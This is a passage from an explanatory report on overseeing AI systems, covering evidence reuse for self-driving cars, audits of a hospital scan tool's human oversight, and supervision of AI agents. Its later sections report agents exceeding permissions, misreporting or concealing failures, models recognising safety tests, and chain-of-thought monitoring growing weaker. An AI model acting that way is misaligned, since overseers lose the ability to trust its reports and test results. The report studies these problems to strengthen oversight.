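- 10%: it is unsafe at both, to the same degree
- 10%: it is safe at the old site and unsafe at the new one.

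A long record without failures at the old site practically rules out the second possibility. The other two remain at 80 to 10, so the confidence that the new site is safe is 80/90, or about 89%. Another ten years without failures at the old site wouldn't help, because we would expect that under both remaining possibilities. If the organisation had been certain from the start that the old site was safe, the split would be 90 to 10. So an organisation that is only 90% sure the new site is no worse can't use the old site's record to become more than 90% confident that the new site is safe. To be more confident, it needs either evidence from the new site or a good reason to be surer about the comparison.

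### City A and City B

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to a self-driving car that moves from City A to City B. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the car causes no more deaths per mile than American drivers did in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles.

A classical calculation for City A, which uses no prior belief about the car's safety, requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. The 90% confidence has to come from evidence other than road tests, for example engineers' separate verification of a simple backup system.

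The car now completes its 69 million miles in City A without a death and moves to City B. The assessor is 99% sure that City B is no more dangerous for the car than City A. The table below multiplies the chance of each possibility before the test by the chance of a clean record in City A if that possibility is true.

| Possibility | Chance before the test | Chance of a clean record in City A | Product |
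| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car is 100 times safer than human drivers in both cities | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.883 |
| It is slightly worse than human drivers in both | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| It is almost perfect in City A and slightly worse than human drivers in City B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

The guaranteed confidence for City B is 0.883 / (0.883 + 0.047 + 0.010) ≈ 94%, just short of the target. According to Zhao and colleagues, the car must drive about 19 million miles in City B without a death to make up for that 1% of doubt. The required mileage grows quickly as the doubt grows.

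| How sure the assessor is that City B is no worse | Guaranteed confidence from City A alone | Clean miles needed in City B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95% | None |
| 99% | 94% | About 19 million |
| 80% | 74% | About 170 million |

The assessor who is 80% sure needs more miles in City B than she needed in City A, despite having more evidence. This is because she began in City A with a strong belief about the car's safety there, whereas for City B she has only a rather doubtful comparison with City A. If she can defend the same strong belief about City B directly, she can start afresh and needs only 69 million miles. It is therefore worth doing the calculation both ways before deciding to rely on the old evidence.

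An extremely long clean record in City A can make testing in City B necessary again. With 99% confidence in the comparison, the car needs no miles in City B under the formula once it has driven about 93 million clean miles in City A, but it needs them again if that record exceeds roughly 14 billion. A car 100 times safer than human drivers would probably have caused a death by then, so such a record makes it more likely that City A is exceptionally easy for the car, which gives little reassurance about its safety in City B.

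### Giving winter evidence partial weight

In the winter and summer example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine the comparison with a direct belief about the new setting. For each season, their assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 *scenarios* (short traffic situations). She is also 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The claim being assessed is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

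In the paper, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4% after 200 summer scenarios without a failure and no winter evidence. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%. They have the same effect as about 120 summer scenarios, so each winter result counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one. The benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates.

The reported percentages seem too high for a true worst case. The stated beliefs permit a prior with an 80% chance that the summer failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, this prior gives

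0.8 × 0.980 / (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.819) ≈ 82.7%,

which is below 84.4%. A similar calculation with the 1,000 winter scenarios gives about 85% instead of 89.9%. The paper omits its proof for brevity, so it is hard to tell where the difference comes from. The old evidence still helps in this calculation, but by about 2 percentage points instead of 5.

The larger difficulty is choosing how sure to be about the comparison. In the City B example, being 99% sure instead of 80% changes the result by about 150 million miles, and few people could say which number matches their own belief. The figures of 9% and 14% support the view that summer is easier, but they don't by themselves show that 90% is the right level of confidence. A company that wants approval has a reason to choose a high number. As with the tolerated harm, someone who doesn't benefit from the approval should choose the number and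 write down the reasons before the calculation.

### Letting exposure grow in stages

An organisation can also start small in the new setting and expand as evidence accumulates. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how fast the organisation can expand. The paper's *confidence horizon* is the amount of future operation for which the organisation can have, say, 95% confidence of having no accident.

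If an organisation is 92% sure at the start that the system has no dangerous design faults, the horizon is five times the accident-free operation so far. A fleet of five vehicles that has run for 24 months without an accident has accumulated 120 vehicle-months, so its horizon is 600 vehicle-months, or ten years if the fleet stays the same size. If a factory adds ten vehicles every month, the fleet reaches 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. Bishop and colleagues show that adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months.

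This is a sensible way to limit harm while learning, and it shows the downside of rapid growth. But a single accident removes all the confidence, and the calculation holds only if future operation resembles the past. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter, and note that one test vehicle can't sample every region where a future fleet will drive.

Staged deployment is weakest when the dangerous condition is rare. If a city has a major blackout once every five years on average, there is about an 82% chance that none will occur during a one-year pilot. Adding cars doesn't solve this, because they all experience the same blackouts. A thousand cars can collect a thousand car-years of ordinary driving in a year, but that is still only one year in which a blackout could happen. When a blackout does happen, it affects the whole enlarged fleet at once, as Waymo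 found in San Francisco.

The organisation should therefore keep a separate count of its experience in each dangerous condition it can name. If the count for blackouts is zero, a million ordinary miles shouldn't justify a larger fleet. A drill can supply some of the missing evidence, but only for conditions someone has thought of.

### When the evidence is about people

The calculations above are about system failures and assume that the failure rate stays the same within each setting, but an overseer's error rate changes. A doctor might catch 95% of the tool's errors in the first half of a shift and 75% in the second, so a test that ends at midnight would make their checking look much better than it is. Doctors also learn which errors to expect, and forget them if they rarely see them. They influence one another too. If a respected consultant tells the night team that the tool is practically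 never wrong, all ten doctors may start checking less carefully in the same week.

A record without harm is also much weaker evidence about overseers than about the system, because overseers have something to catch only when the system makes an error. In a thousand night scans without harm, the hospital's doctors get only about ten chances to catch a missed bleed. Staged deployment can limit the harm from poor oversight, but it can't replace seeded errors, because it gives overseers so few errors to catch. If the hospital began by running the tool one night a week, its doctors would get about three such chances a year.

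Better software can even make oversight worse. Zhao and colleagues note that as a self-driving car improves, its safety driver may pay less attention, trust it more and become less able to step in. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Suppose the tool misses 20 bleeds a year, 12 obvious and 8 subtle, and doctors catch 95% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones. They catch about 15 of the 20, or 77%. An update then removes 10 of the obvious misses. The tool now makes half as many errors, but the doctors' detection rate falls to 59%, even if they are as attentive as before. The number of bleeds that nobody catches falls only from 4.6 to 4.1. Someone who correctly believes that the new version of the tool is "no worse" may therefore still be wrong to assume that the detection rate has held up.

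For these reasons, results about equipment usually carry over to a new setting better than results about people.

| Result from the day shift | What it depends on | Use for the night shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An override removes the flag within five seconds | Software, network | Reuse after a few checks, if both are unchanged |
| Suspending the tool stops it from reordering the queue | Software, settings | Reuse after a few checks, but reassess whether first come, first served is safe at night |
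| The treating team responds within ten minutes | Staff, distance, workload | Test again |
| Radiologists catch 90% of missed bleeds | Skill, fatigue, workload, kinds of error | Don't count it; test the night doctors |

Even a stop command that always worked by day can fail in the new setting if a different connection keeps it from arriving. But the hospital can retest the command in an afternoon, so it has little to gain from arguing about whether the old result still applies. Reusing the radiologists' detection rate would save far more work, since a new test takes at least 59 seeded errors, but the case for reusing that result is the weakest.

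The conservative method leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the hospital is 60% sure that its radiologists' detection rate is good enough, and 30% sure that a junior doctor working alone is no worse than they are. In Zhao and colleagues' model, the worst-case confidence is zero whenever two such percentages add up to 100% or less, however good the old results are. Here they add up to 90%, so the radiologists' results can't show that the junior doctor is good enough, even if that is true.

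If the hospital does want to reuse old results, it needs detailed records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can either allow a car's planned move or intervene. In their example, the monitor raises two false alarms and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions. A log that records only "four failures" would look the same if the monitor had missed four dangers. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their example log also records the conditions of each decision, such as dry daylight on city streets, a range of speeds and the software version.

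The equivalent for oversight is to record, for each error the overseer makes, whether they missed an AI mistake or rejected a correct output, who was on duty, how far into the shift it happened and how many other cases were waiting. If the day shift's log has these details, the hospital can pick out the hours when one radiologist was alone and busy, which resemble the night shift more than the average day does. It can also see which bleeds the radiologists missed and include similar ones when it tests the night doctors.

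## Checking oversight while the system is in use

Detailed records are also useful after the hospital has approved the tool for the night shift, because someone has to keep checking that the doctors still catch its errors. If that person comes from outside the hospital, the log has to be detailed enough for them to work out what happened to a particular patient on a night several months earlier.

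### What a log has to hold

The invented hospital might record the following for a scan that the tool wrongly marked as clear.

| What an outsider needs to know | Log entry |
| --- | --- |
| What the tool received | Scan 20418, arrived at 03:12, with a code that would change if anyone altered the image |
| What it produced | "Clear", bleed score 0.08, sixth place in the queue |
| Which version was running | Version 4.1, set to flag scores above 0.30 |
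| What the doctor saw | "Clear" was on the screen when she opened the scan at 03:31; she viewed 38 of 40 images |
| How long she had | Scan open for 9 minutes; one more scan and four patients waiting |
| What she changed | "Clear" to "bleed" at 03:40, after a call to the consultant; reason: "thin bleed, left side" |

An auditor needs to know what was on the doctor's screen and how many patients were waiting. Engineers may not think to record either, because they can repair software without that information. If nobody recorded whether the doctor saw the word "clear" before she looked at the scan, nobody can tell later whether the tool's answer could have influenced hers.

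The log also needs an entry when the doctor changes nothing. Otherwise it contains only overrides and omits the errors she accepted. The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, allows such entries because its definition of an "event" includes an expected change that doesn't occur. The draft also links the storage period to the harm. If the harm is irreversible, the logs must be kept until someone can identify and attribute it. A hospital that deletes its logs after 30 days could lose the record of a bleed that doctors don't discover until the sixth week.

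### The state of the logging standards

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically while they operate. Two unfinished standards cover how to do this. Adam Leon Smith explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical specification, and that prEN 18229-1 connects it to European law.

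In June 2026 the international standard had just reached the final draft stage, and the European one had gone out for public enquiry. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official list from Luxembourg, listed both as still under development in July. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an undated page, also lists the international one as a final draft. prEN 18229-1 is due to be published on 30 May 2027. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, have decided that some AI standards can skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well, in which case comments from the enquiry will be addressed only in the next version. The AI Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

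Both drafts cover the system in more detail than the overseer. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft international standard, includes human oversight among the things that can trigger a log entry, and gives a user's override as an example. It also says logs can include surrounding conditions such as user load. But the information that logs must contain, as VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises it, is mostly about errors and how the system handled them, along with timestamps and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

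In prEN 18229-1, traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct how the system functioned, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A hospital could achieve this traceability without recording how long any doctor looked at a scan. For remote biometric identification, the log must also identify the people who verified a match, but their names are weak evidence that they checked it carefully.

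The hospital should therefore treat the standards as a minimum and add its own log entries about the overseer. Logging can slow a system down, according to the ISO/IEC draft, and doctors may reasonably object to their employer timing them on each scan. Using the timings only for audits, and not for performance reviews, would ease that objection and give doctors less reason to manipulate them.

### The proof drill

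A complete log is of little use if nobody can find the right entries. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, a 2026 essay by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes a regular exercise to test this. The organisation takes one recent case in which an AI output changed something important, such as a patient's place in a queue. A team then has a limited time to assemble a file that an independent reviewer can follow from start to finish. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work and would adjust it to the risk. The file has to contain:

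- what happened and when, including the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits
- what was running, including the version, the important settings and the approval of any major change
- the main inputs that shaped the outcome, and where they came from
- who was responsible for review, what checks took place and what changed afterwards.

In his example, an AI tool gives a customer's complaint low priority and an investigator asks why. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no record that links the complaint to the tool's output, any human review and the final decision.

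The drill takes few enough resources for a regulator to use in a routine inspection. If an organisation fails, Bouzoukas requires it to fix the gap and repeat the drill, but doesn't treat the failure as proof of wrongdoing. A single success is weak evidence that the records are complete. If 10% of the hospital's cases have incomplete records, checking one random case reveals the problem 10% of the time, while checking ten reveals it about 65% of the time. The regulator should choose the cases, since the hospital would be tempted to choose ones with good records. Because 72 hours is long enough to invent a missing explanation, the reviewer should accept only explanations that someone recorded at the time.

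Passing the drill proves traceability, meaning that the organisation can show what happened, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about the case. If the doctor opened a scan and clicked "agree" after four seconds, the hospital could still produce a complete file. Recording a written reason, which the oversight template by Gaube and colleagues includes, helps a little, but a doctor can type "no bleed seen" without having looked at the scan.

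### An audit from start to finish

An auditor has to look at more than the files to find out whether the doctors are really checking. The conditions are a sensible place to start, because they show where to look next.

The auditor compares the rota, the scanner's log and the phone records with the approved conditions. Suppose more than two head scans arrived in an hour on 12 of the last 90 nights, and an untested temporary doctor was on duty on 5 others. The hospital has no evidence that its oversight works in the conditions of those 17 nights, though this doesn't mean that anyone missed a bleed.

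The auditor then samples cases, some at random from the whole period and extra ones from the 17 nights. The sample has to include scans where the doctor agreed with the tool. With 59 random cases, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any problem that affects 5% of cases, such as missing timestamps. But the tool misses a bleed in only 1% of night scans, so there is a 55% chance that the sample contains no missed bleed.

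For that reason, the auditor also reviews cases where the correct diagnosis became known later. Return visits, further scans or surgery may reveal bleeds that the tool missed, and the log shows what the doctor did about each one. This method will probably overestimate the share of missed bleeds that doctors catch. Say the tool misses 20 bleeds in a year and the doctors catch 12 of them. Of the other eight patients, three return to this hospital and five recover at home or go elsewhere. The hospital knows of only 15 missed bleeds, 12 of which its doctors caught, so their detection rate appears to be 80% instead of the true 60%.

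Specialists could look for the other bleeds by rereading scans that both the tool and the doctor called clear. If there are 1,600 of these scans and eight show a bleed, a random sample of 300 will contain 1.5 bleeds on average, with a 19% chance of containing none. Rereading the sample at 8 minutes per scan takes 40 hours. Contacting patients or checking other hospitals' records may be more productive. In some fields, the correct answer is never known. For example, an employer doesn't learn how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

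Interviews come next, so that the auditor can ask about particular cases. A doctor is more likely to speak freely if her manager isn't in the room. "When did you last overrule the tool, and what happened afterwards?" is a better question than "Do you feel able to overrule the tool?", because it asks about an event that the auditor can check. Interviews can also reveal pressures that the log doesn't record. Some managers in the Polish job centres discouraged overrides, for example, and Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward accepting the AI's output quickly.

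The last step is an unannounced test, with seeded errors and a staged request to suspend the tool. The auditor runs it under the conditions where oversight now looks weakest, perhaps a busy Saturday night, and follows the earlier rules for protecting real patients. One senior person has to know about the test in case a real emergency interrupts it. It also helps to leave this test until last because the whole department will expect another once the auditor has run one.

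### What the indicators can mean

Between audits, the hospital will want numbers it can read from the log every month. Each number has at least one innocent and one worrying explanation.

| Indicator | Innocent reading | Worrying reading | How to tell them apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review time falls from 9 minutes to 4 | Doctors have learned to use the display | Doctors look only where the tool has put a mark | See whether they still slow down for difficult scans |
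| Few calls to the consultant | Few scans were doubtful | Doctors are afraid to wake the consultant | Interview doctors; reread scans they found difficult |
| Many calls to the consultant | There was a run of difficult cases | The tool has got worse, or new doctors lack training | Have a radiologist reread the scans behind the calls |
| Doctors nearly always agree with the tool | The tool is nearly always right | Doctors accept whatever it produces | Count how many known errors they caught |
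| Every override has the same reason | The form offers only three choices | Doctors fill in the form without thinking | Compare the reasons with the scans |

Long review times are ambiguous too, since a doctor may have opened a scan and then left to treat a patient. If managers respond to short times by requiring at least five minutes per scan, doctors will probably keep scans open for five minutes whether or not they spend that time reviewing them.

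High agreement can sometimes prove that oversight is bad, but never that it is good. If the tool is wrong on 10% of scans, counting both false alarms and missed bleeds, and doctors overrule it on only 1%, they correct at most a tenth of its errors. In general, the detection rate can't exceed the share of outputs that people overrule divided by the share that are wrong. This check requires an estimate of the tool's error rate, but a rough one is enough when the gap is this large.

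### Loss of skill

Doctors may also become worse at checking because they get less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly with industrial plants in mind. Designers automate a job because a machine does it better or more reliably than a person, and then ask the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Someone who rarely does the job by hand gradually loses the skill, but the machine tends to fail in unusual situations, which require more skill than usual. People are also bad at watching for long periods when almost nothing happens.

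A very reliable system may therefore require more training for its overseers than an unreliable one, because it gives them so little practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience. The same could happen in the hospital once its junior doctors have trained with the tool from their first day. The hospital has one advantage over Bainbridge's plants because its doctors still read every scan, although with the tool's answer in front of them.

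The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps at the end of 2021. It measured the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. When the rate is higher, fewer patients later develop or die of bowel cancer.

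*Augmentation or erosion?* looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, comparing the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true fall could be quite small. The association remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

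Whether AI caused the fall is less certain. The review notes that the later patients may have been different, that the season may have mattered, and that detection may have been falling anyway. The study had no comparison group of centres that didn't introduce AI. According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. This makes it unlikely that doctors saved the AI for patients with more polyps, but it doesn't make the patients before and after the change comparable.

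The researchers also found that rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Chance could also explain the larger fall, because a centre whose rate was high partly by luck will tend to have a lower rate in the next three months, with or without AI.

Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have become used to waiting for the software to mark something, and searched less actively when it was off. That would be just as bad for patients but might be easier to reverse. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later paper, describes the evidence as scarce. The Polish study is therefore a good reason to test for loss of skill,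 but we can't reliably predict from it how large the loss will be.

The hospital can look for both problems by repeating its earlier comparison between scans read without the tool and scans the tool wrongly marked "clear". If the doctors get worse at both, they have probably lost skill and need regular practice without the tool. If they get worse only at the wrongly marked scans, they are probably relying on the tool more. To be reasonably sure of noticing a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of bleeds they catch, the hospital needs about 200 scans with bleeds for each condition in each round. Ten doctors could read 20 each, which would reveal a change in the team but not in most individuals. The first round should take place before the tool arrives, because the hospital can't measure that baseline later.

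### When to test again

The changes listed earlier, such as a new site or software version, should each trigger a review. But skill can decline while the staff, software and workload all stay the same, so the hospital also needs tests at fixed dates.

The right interval between tests depends on how much harm could build up before the next one. Suppose the detection rate drops from 90% to 70% at some point in the year. With 20 missed bleeds a year, four more would go uncorrected annually. On average, a yearly test would find the drop after six months, when it had affected about two patients, while a quarterly test would find it after about six weeks, when it had affected about half a patient.

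But four full tests a year would mean planting 236 errors among 2,000 real scans. Doctors would then see a bleed the tool had missed in about 11% of scans instead of 1%, which would probably make them much more alert than usual. As a compromise, the hospital could plant five errors a month and investigate whenever doctors have missed four or more of the last 15. If the share of planted errors they catch fell to 70%, three months' results would have a 70% chance of triggering an investigation. If it were still 90%, the hospital would investigate unnecessarily about 6% of the time. It can then run a full test after a result that triggers an investigation or after one of the listed changes, and at least once a year. The Polish result suggests holding the first full test about three months after the tool arrives.

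### Who should do the audit

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 defines an audit as independent, but the definition includes internal audits, which an organisation conducts itself or commissions, as well as audits by customers and outside bodies. Internal auditors are well placed to run the monthly checks because they know the department and can easily visit at 3 a.m., but they work for the people whose decisions they are judging.

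In many cases the deployer chooses and pays the outside auditor, and can hire a more lenient one next year. The auditor can keep the contract without lying, by sampling quiet nights, announcing the visit in advance, or describing a serious failure as an opportunity for improvement.

Portail Qualité lists a published standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and procedures for AI. Someone qualified to audit these may still not know how to tell whether a doctor would notice a bleed on a scan. For the night shift, the audit team needs a radiologist who can judge disputed scans and someone who can run a seeded-error test.

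It would be better for a regulator or insurer to assign the auditor and pay it from a fund that all hospitals contribute to. A fixed term of several years would keep a hospital from dropping an auditor after a bad report, and a second auditor could repeat a few of the checks to see whether the results agree. The body that assigns the auditor also needs to be independent. A health ministry that runs the hospitals and wants shorter queues, for instance, has its own reasons to prefer a good result.

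Until such a scheme exists, the hospital can at least let the people who set its tolerated level of harm choose the auditor, rather than leave the choice to the managers who want the night shift to continue. The contract should let the auditor pick the cases and the date of the unannounced test, and should guarantee payment whatever the auditor finds.

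## AI agents whose uses cannot be listed in advance

The hospital's auditor knows what the head-scan tool is for, but an *AI agent* has no fixed job. An agent is a system in which a model, usually a language model, works through a task in many steps by using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that edits files. The user sets the task, the agent chooses the steps, and someone may connect more tools later. The same agent might sort files one day and book flights the next.

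Approved conditions are hard to write for AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. If an agent has 10 tools and uses one at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences, and adding two more tools multiplies that number by about 38. Testing even a reasonable sample costs much more than testing a system that gives single answers, and Mitchell and colleagues think most deployers can't afford it.

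A company can still describe what the agent can reach. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a combination of the model, the surrounding software (including its memory, tools and permissions), the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that gives it authority. A change to any of these can change what people have to oversee, even if the model stays the same. The company might therefore approve the agent on the conditions that it reads, moves and deletes files on only one shared drive, sends nothing outside the company, and takes tasks only from five named employees. Connecting it to email would take it outside those conditions and trigger a review. These limits reduce the harm the agent can do, but they don't show that anyone would notice a mistake it made within them.

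### Where a person can step in

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to sort 40,000 files by client and delete the duplicates. The agent deletes a signed contract because an unsigned draft has the same name. It also moves a payroll spreadsheet into a folder that all staff can open, and moves some invoices out of the folder the accounting software reads them from.

| What the manager does | What she sees | What she could catch | What she would probably miss |
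| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves the plan | "Find duplicates, create client folders, move files, delete duplicates" | A step she doesn't want, such as deleting anything at all | That "duplicate" means "same name" |
| Approves each action | A request to move or delete one file | The deletion of a contract she recognises | The effect on the accounting software, because each move looks harmless |
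| Watches the agent work | Ten moves a second | A sudden flood of deletions | One payroll spreadsheet among thousands of files |
| Reviews the result | Tidy folders and the agent's summary | Files in the wrong client's folder | The missing contract, because nothing marks where it was |

Approving an agent's plan takes little time, but the agent can depart from the plan, for example by trying something else when a step fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

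Approving every action would take the manager far too long, about 56 hours at five seconds per file. If she only watches, the whole job takes 67 minutes, but if she notices a problem after five minutes, the agent has already moved 3,000 files. Stopping it then keeps the other 37,000 files where they are but doesn't move the 3,000 back.

To review the result properly, she needs a list of the files as they were before the agent started. The agent's summary is a poor substitute, and the drive's log is better evidence, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their actions or conceal failures. Even a perfect review comes too late to keep the payroll spreadsheet private if a colleague has already opened it.

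### How agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way developers currently design agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The overseer is usually also the user, who wants to get a task done and has to keep approving requests before the agent will continue. After enough of these requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as *approval fatigue*. The agent also reasons, chooses tools and changes plans faster than anyone can read the record of it.

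The longer-term problem is the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in industrial plants. A developer who leaves the coding to an agent gets less practice at the work she has to check. She may never have had the skill, for instance if the agent writes in a programming language that is new to her.

Approvals may also affect the agent, because developers often train and evaluate models on how people respond to them. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts this as a success, training could favour confident plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it. Overseers would then check the next plan even less carefully.

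The evidence for these claims varies in strength. The arithmetic above shows the workload, and users report that approving requests is tedious. Much of the evidence for skill loss comes from other kinds of automation, or from uses such as writing essays with a chatbot. The effect on training is a hypothesis, and the paper calls the loop "potential".

It is also useful to keep fatigue and skill loss apart, because a break can cure fatigue but won't bring back a lost skill.

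One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but experience could still teach people which requests deserve attention. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these would help, but a tired person may not read them, and an explanation can be wrong.

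The proposed remedies cover both the software and the workplace. One is for people to record their own view before they see the agent's. In the example, the manager could first list the files that must stay where they are. If her list included the payroll folder and the invoices, she could check the plan against it and prevent two of the three mistakes. The agent could also pause before a serious step to ask her a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", or group related changes so that she can judge them together.

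Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without the agent. They can plant errors in the agent's output and give an overseer who misses them a rest or more training. They can also make sure that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from its approval. For example, the office manager wants the files sorted by Friday, so someone else could approve the deletions.

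Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, that people may game the measures, and that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. They recommend combining several remedies. Breaks, rotation, planted errors and separate approvers seem the best place to start because they don't depend on overseers noticing their own fatigue.

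### What an approval rate can show

A company can easily count how often its staff approve an agent's requests. That rate depends heavily on what the agent asks about, so a very high rate may not be a sign of approval fatigue.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests in a month, 950 to open files and 50 to delete or share them. Staff refuse 10 of the requests to delete or share files and approve everything else, so the approval rate is 99%. The company then lets the agent open files without asking. The next month staff again refuse 10 of 50 requests to delete or share files, and the approval rate falls to 80% even though they are exactly as careful as before.

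The rate can mislead in other ways. If someone clicks "always allow", one decision covers thousands of later actions, which may not appear in the count. If someone refuses a request and then approves a safer version from the agent, the rate for those two decisions is 50%, even though the oversight worked well.

Approval rates are more useful when the company separates them by type of action and, as with the hospital's overrides, compares them with an estimate of how many requests were bad. The company can also look at review times, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. If the agent's tasks become more complicated but reviewers spend no more time on them and approve just as many, the reviewers have probably stopped checking carefully. The company could test this more directly by planting errors.

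### Asking only about what can't be undone

If people's attention is limited, it makes sense to focus it on the actions that matter most. One policy is to require human approval only for the agent's irreversible actions.

In the example, the agent can move files back but can't restore deleted ones. If it flags 3,000 files as duplicates, a simple program can compare their contents and confirm that 2,800 are exact copies. The other 200 have the same name as another file but different contents. The manager could spend a minute on each of these and finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes, instead of five seconds on each of 40,000 files. The signed contract would be among the 200, so she would have a good chance of saving it.

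OpenAI gives developers similar advice for agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. It says the developers' software should deny unauthorised actions, hold ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them, and refuse to proceed if no reviewer is available.

Deciding which actions are irreversible is harder than it looks, because undoing an action doesn't always undo the harm. The agent can move the payroll spreadsheet back in a second, but it can't make colleagues forget the salaries they have read. It can also return the invoices, though perhaps only after the company has missed a payment. Every new tool also brings actions that nobody has classified yet, and the safe default is to require approval for those.

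An overseer who sees only 200 requests also knows less about what the agent is doing than one who has followed the whole job, and may judge those requests less well. For most office work this seems worth accepting, because nobody can follow the whole job carefully anyway.

So the policy is a sensible default if it also covers payments, messages to outsiders and anything that lets more people see a file. The company can improve it by making more actions reversible. If the agent moves "deleted" files to a holding folder for 60 days, the manager can review the finished result and see whether anyone complains before the files are permanently deleted.

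### Why good conduct in tests may not last

A company that can't list an agent's uses can rely on how well the agent behaved in tests only if it behaves the same way when the task is real. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the company's safety tests of that model, reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested.

A test result is harder to interpret if the agent recognised the test, although recognition doesn't prove that the agent behaved differently. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 2 of 1,000 test tasks, or 0.2%. If it recognised 700 of the tasks as tests and behaved perfectly in those, both violations came from the other 300, a rate of about 0.7%. The company should expect the higher rate in real work, where the agent has no test to recognise. If the agent recognised every test, the company might learn nothing from the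 results about how the agent behaves in real work.

The tester usually can't tell which tasks the agent recognised as tests. The agent may write that a task looks artificial, but it may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. More realistic tests help, and so does comparing the test results with the agent's behaviour in closely monitored real work.

Tests can also miss problems because they are shorter or narrower than real work. In July 2026, OpenAI restored limited internal access to a model built for long tasks, after pausing its use because of safety failures. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that monitored use inside the company had revealed behaviour that the earlier tests missed. OpenAI's explanation was that the persistence that let the model work for long periods also gave it more opportunities to go wrong. This explanation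 could apply whether or not the model recognised any test. It is a good reason to start with limited, monitored use, whatever the test results.

### Visible reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can use this text to find out what an agent is about to do. There is too much of it for people to read, so another AI model often reads it and alerts a person to anything worrying. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this kind of monitoring was promising but fragile.

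Monitoring has become a weaker basis for oversight. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

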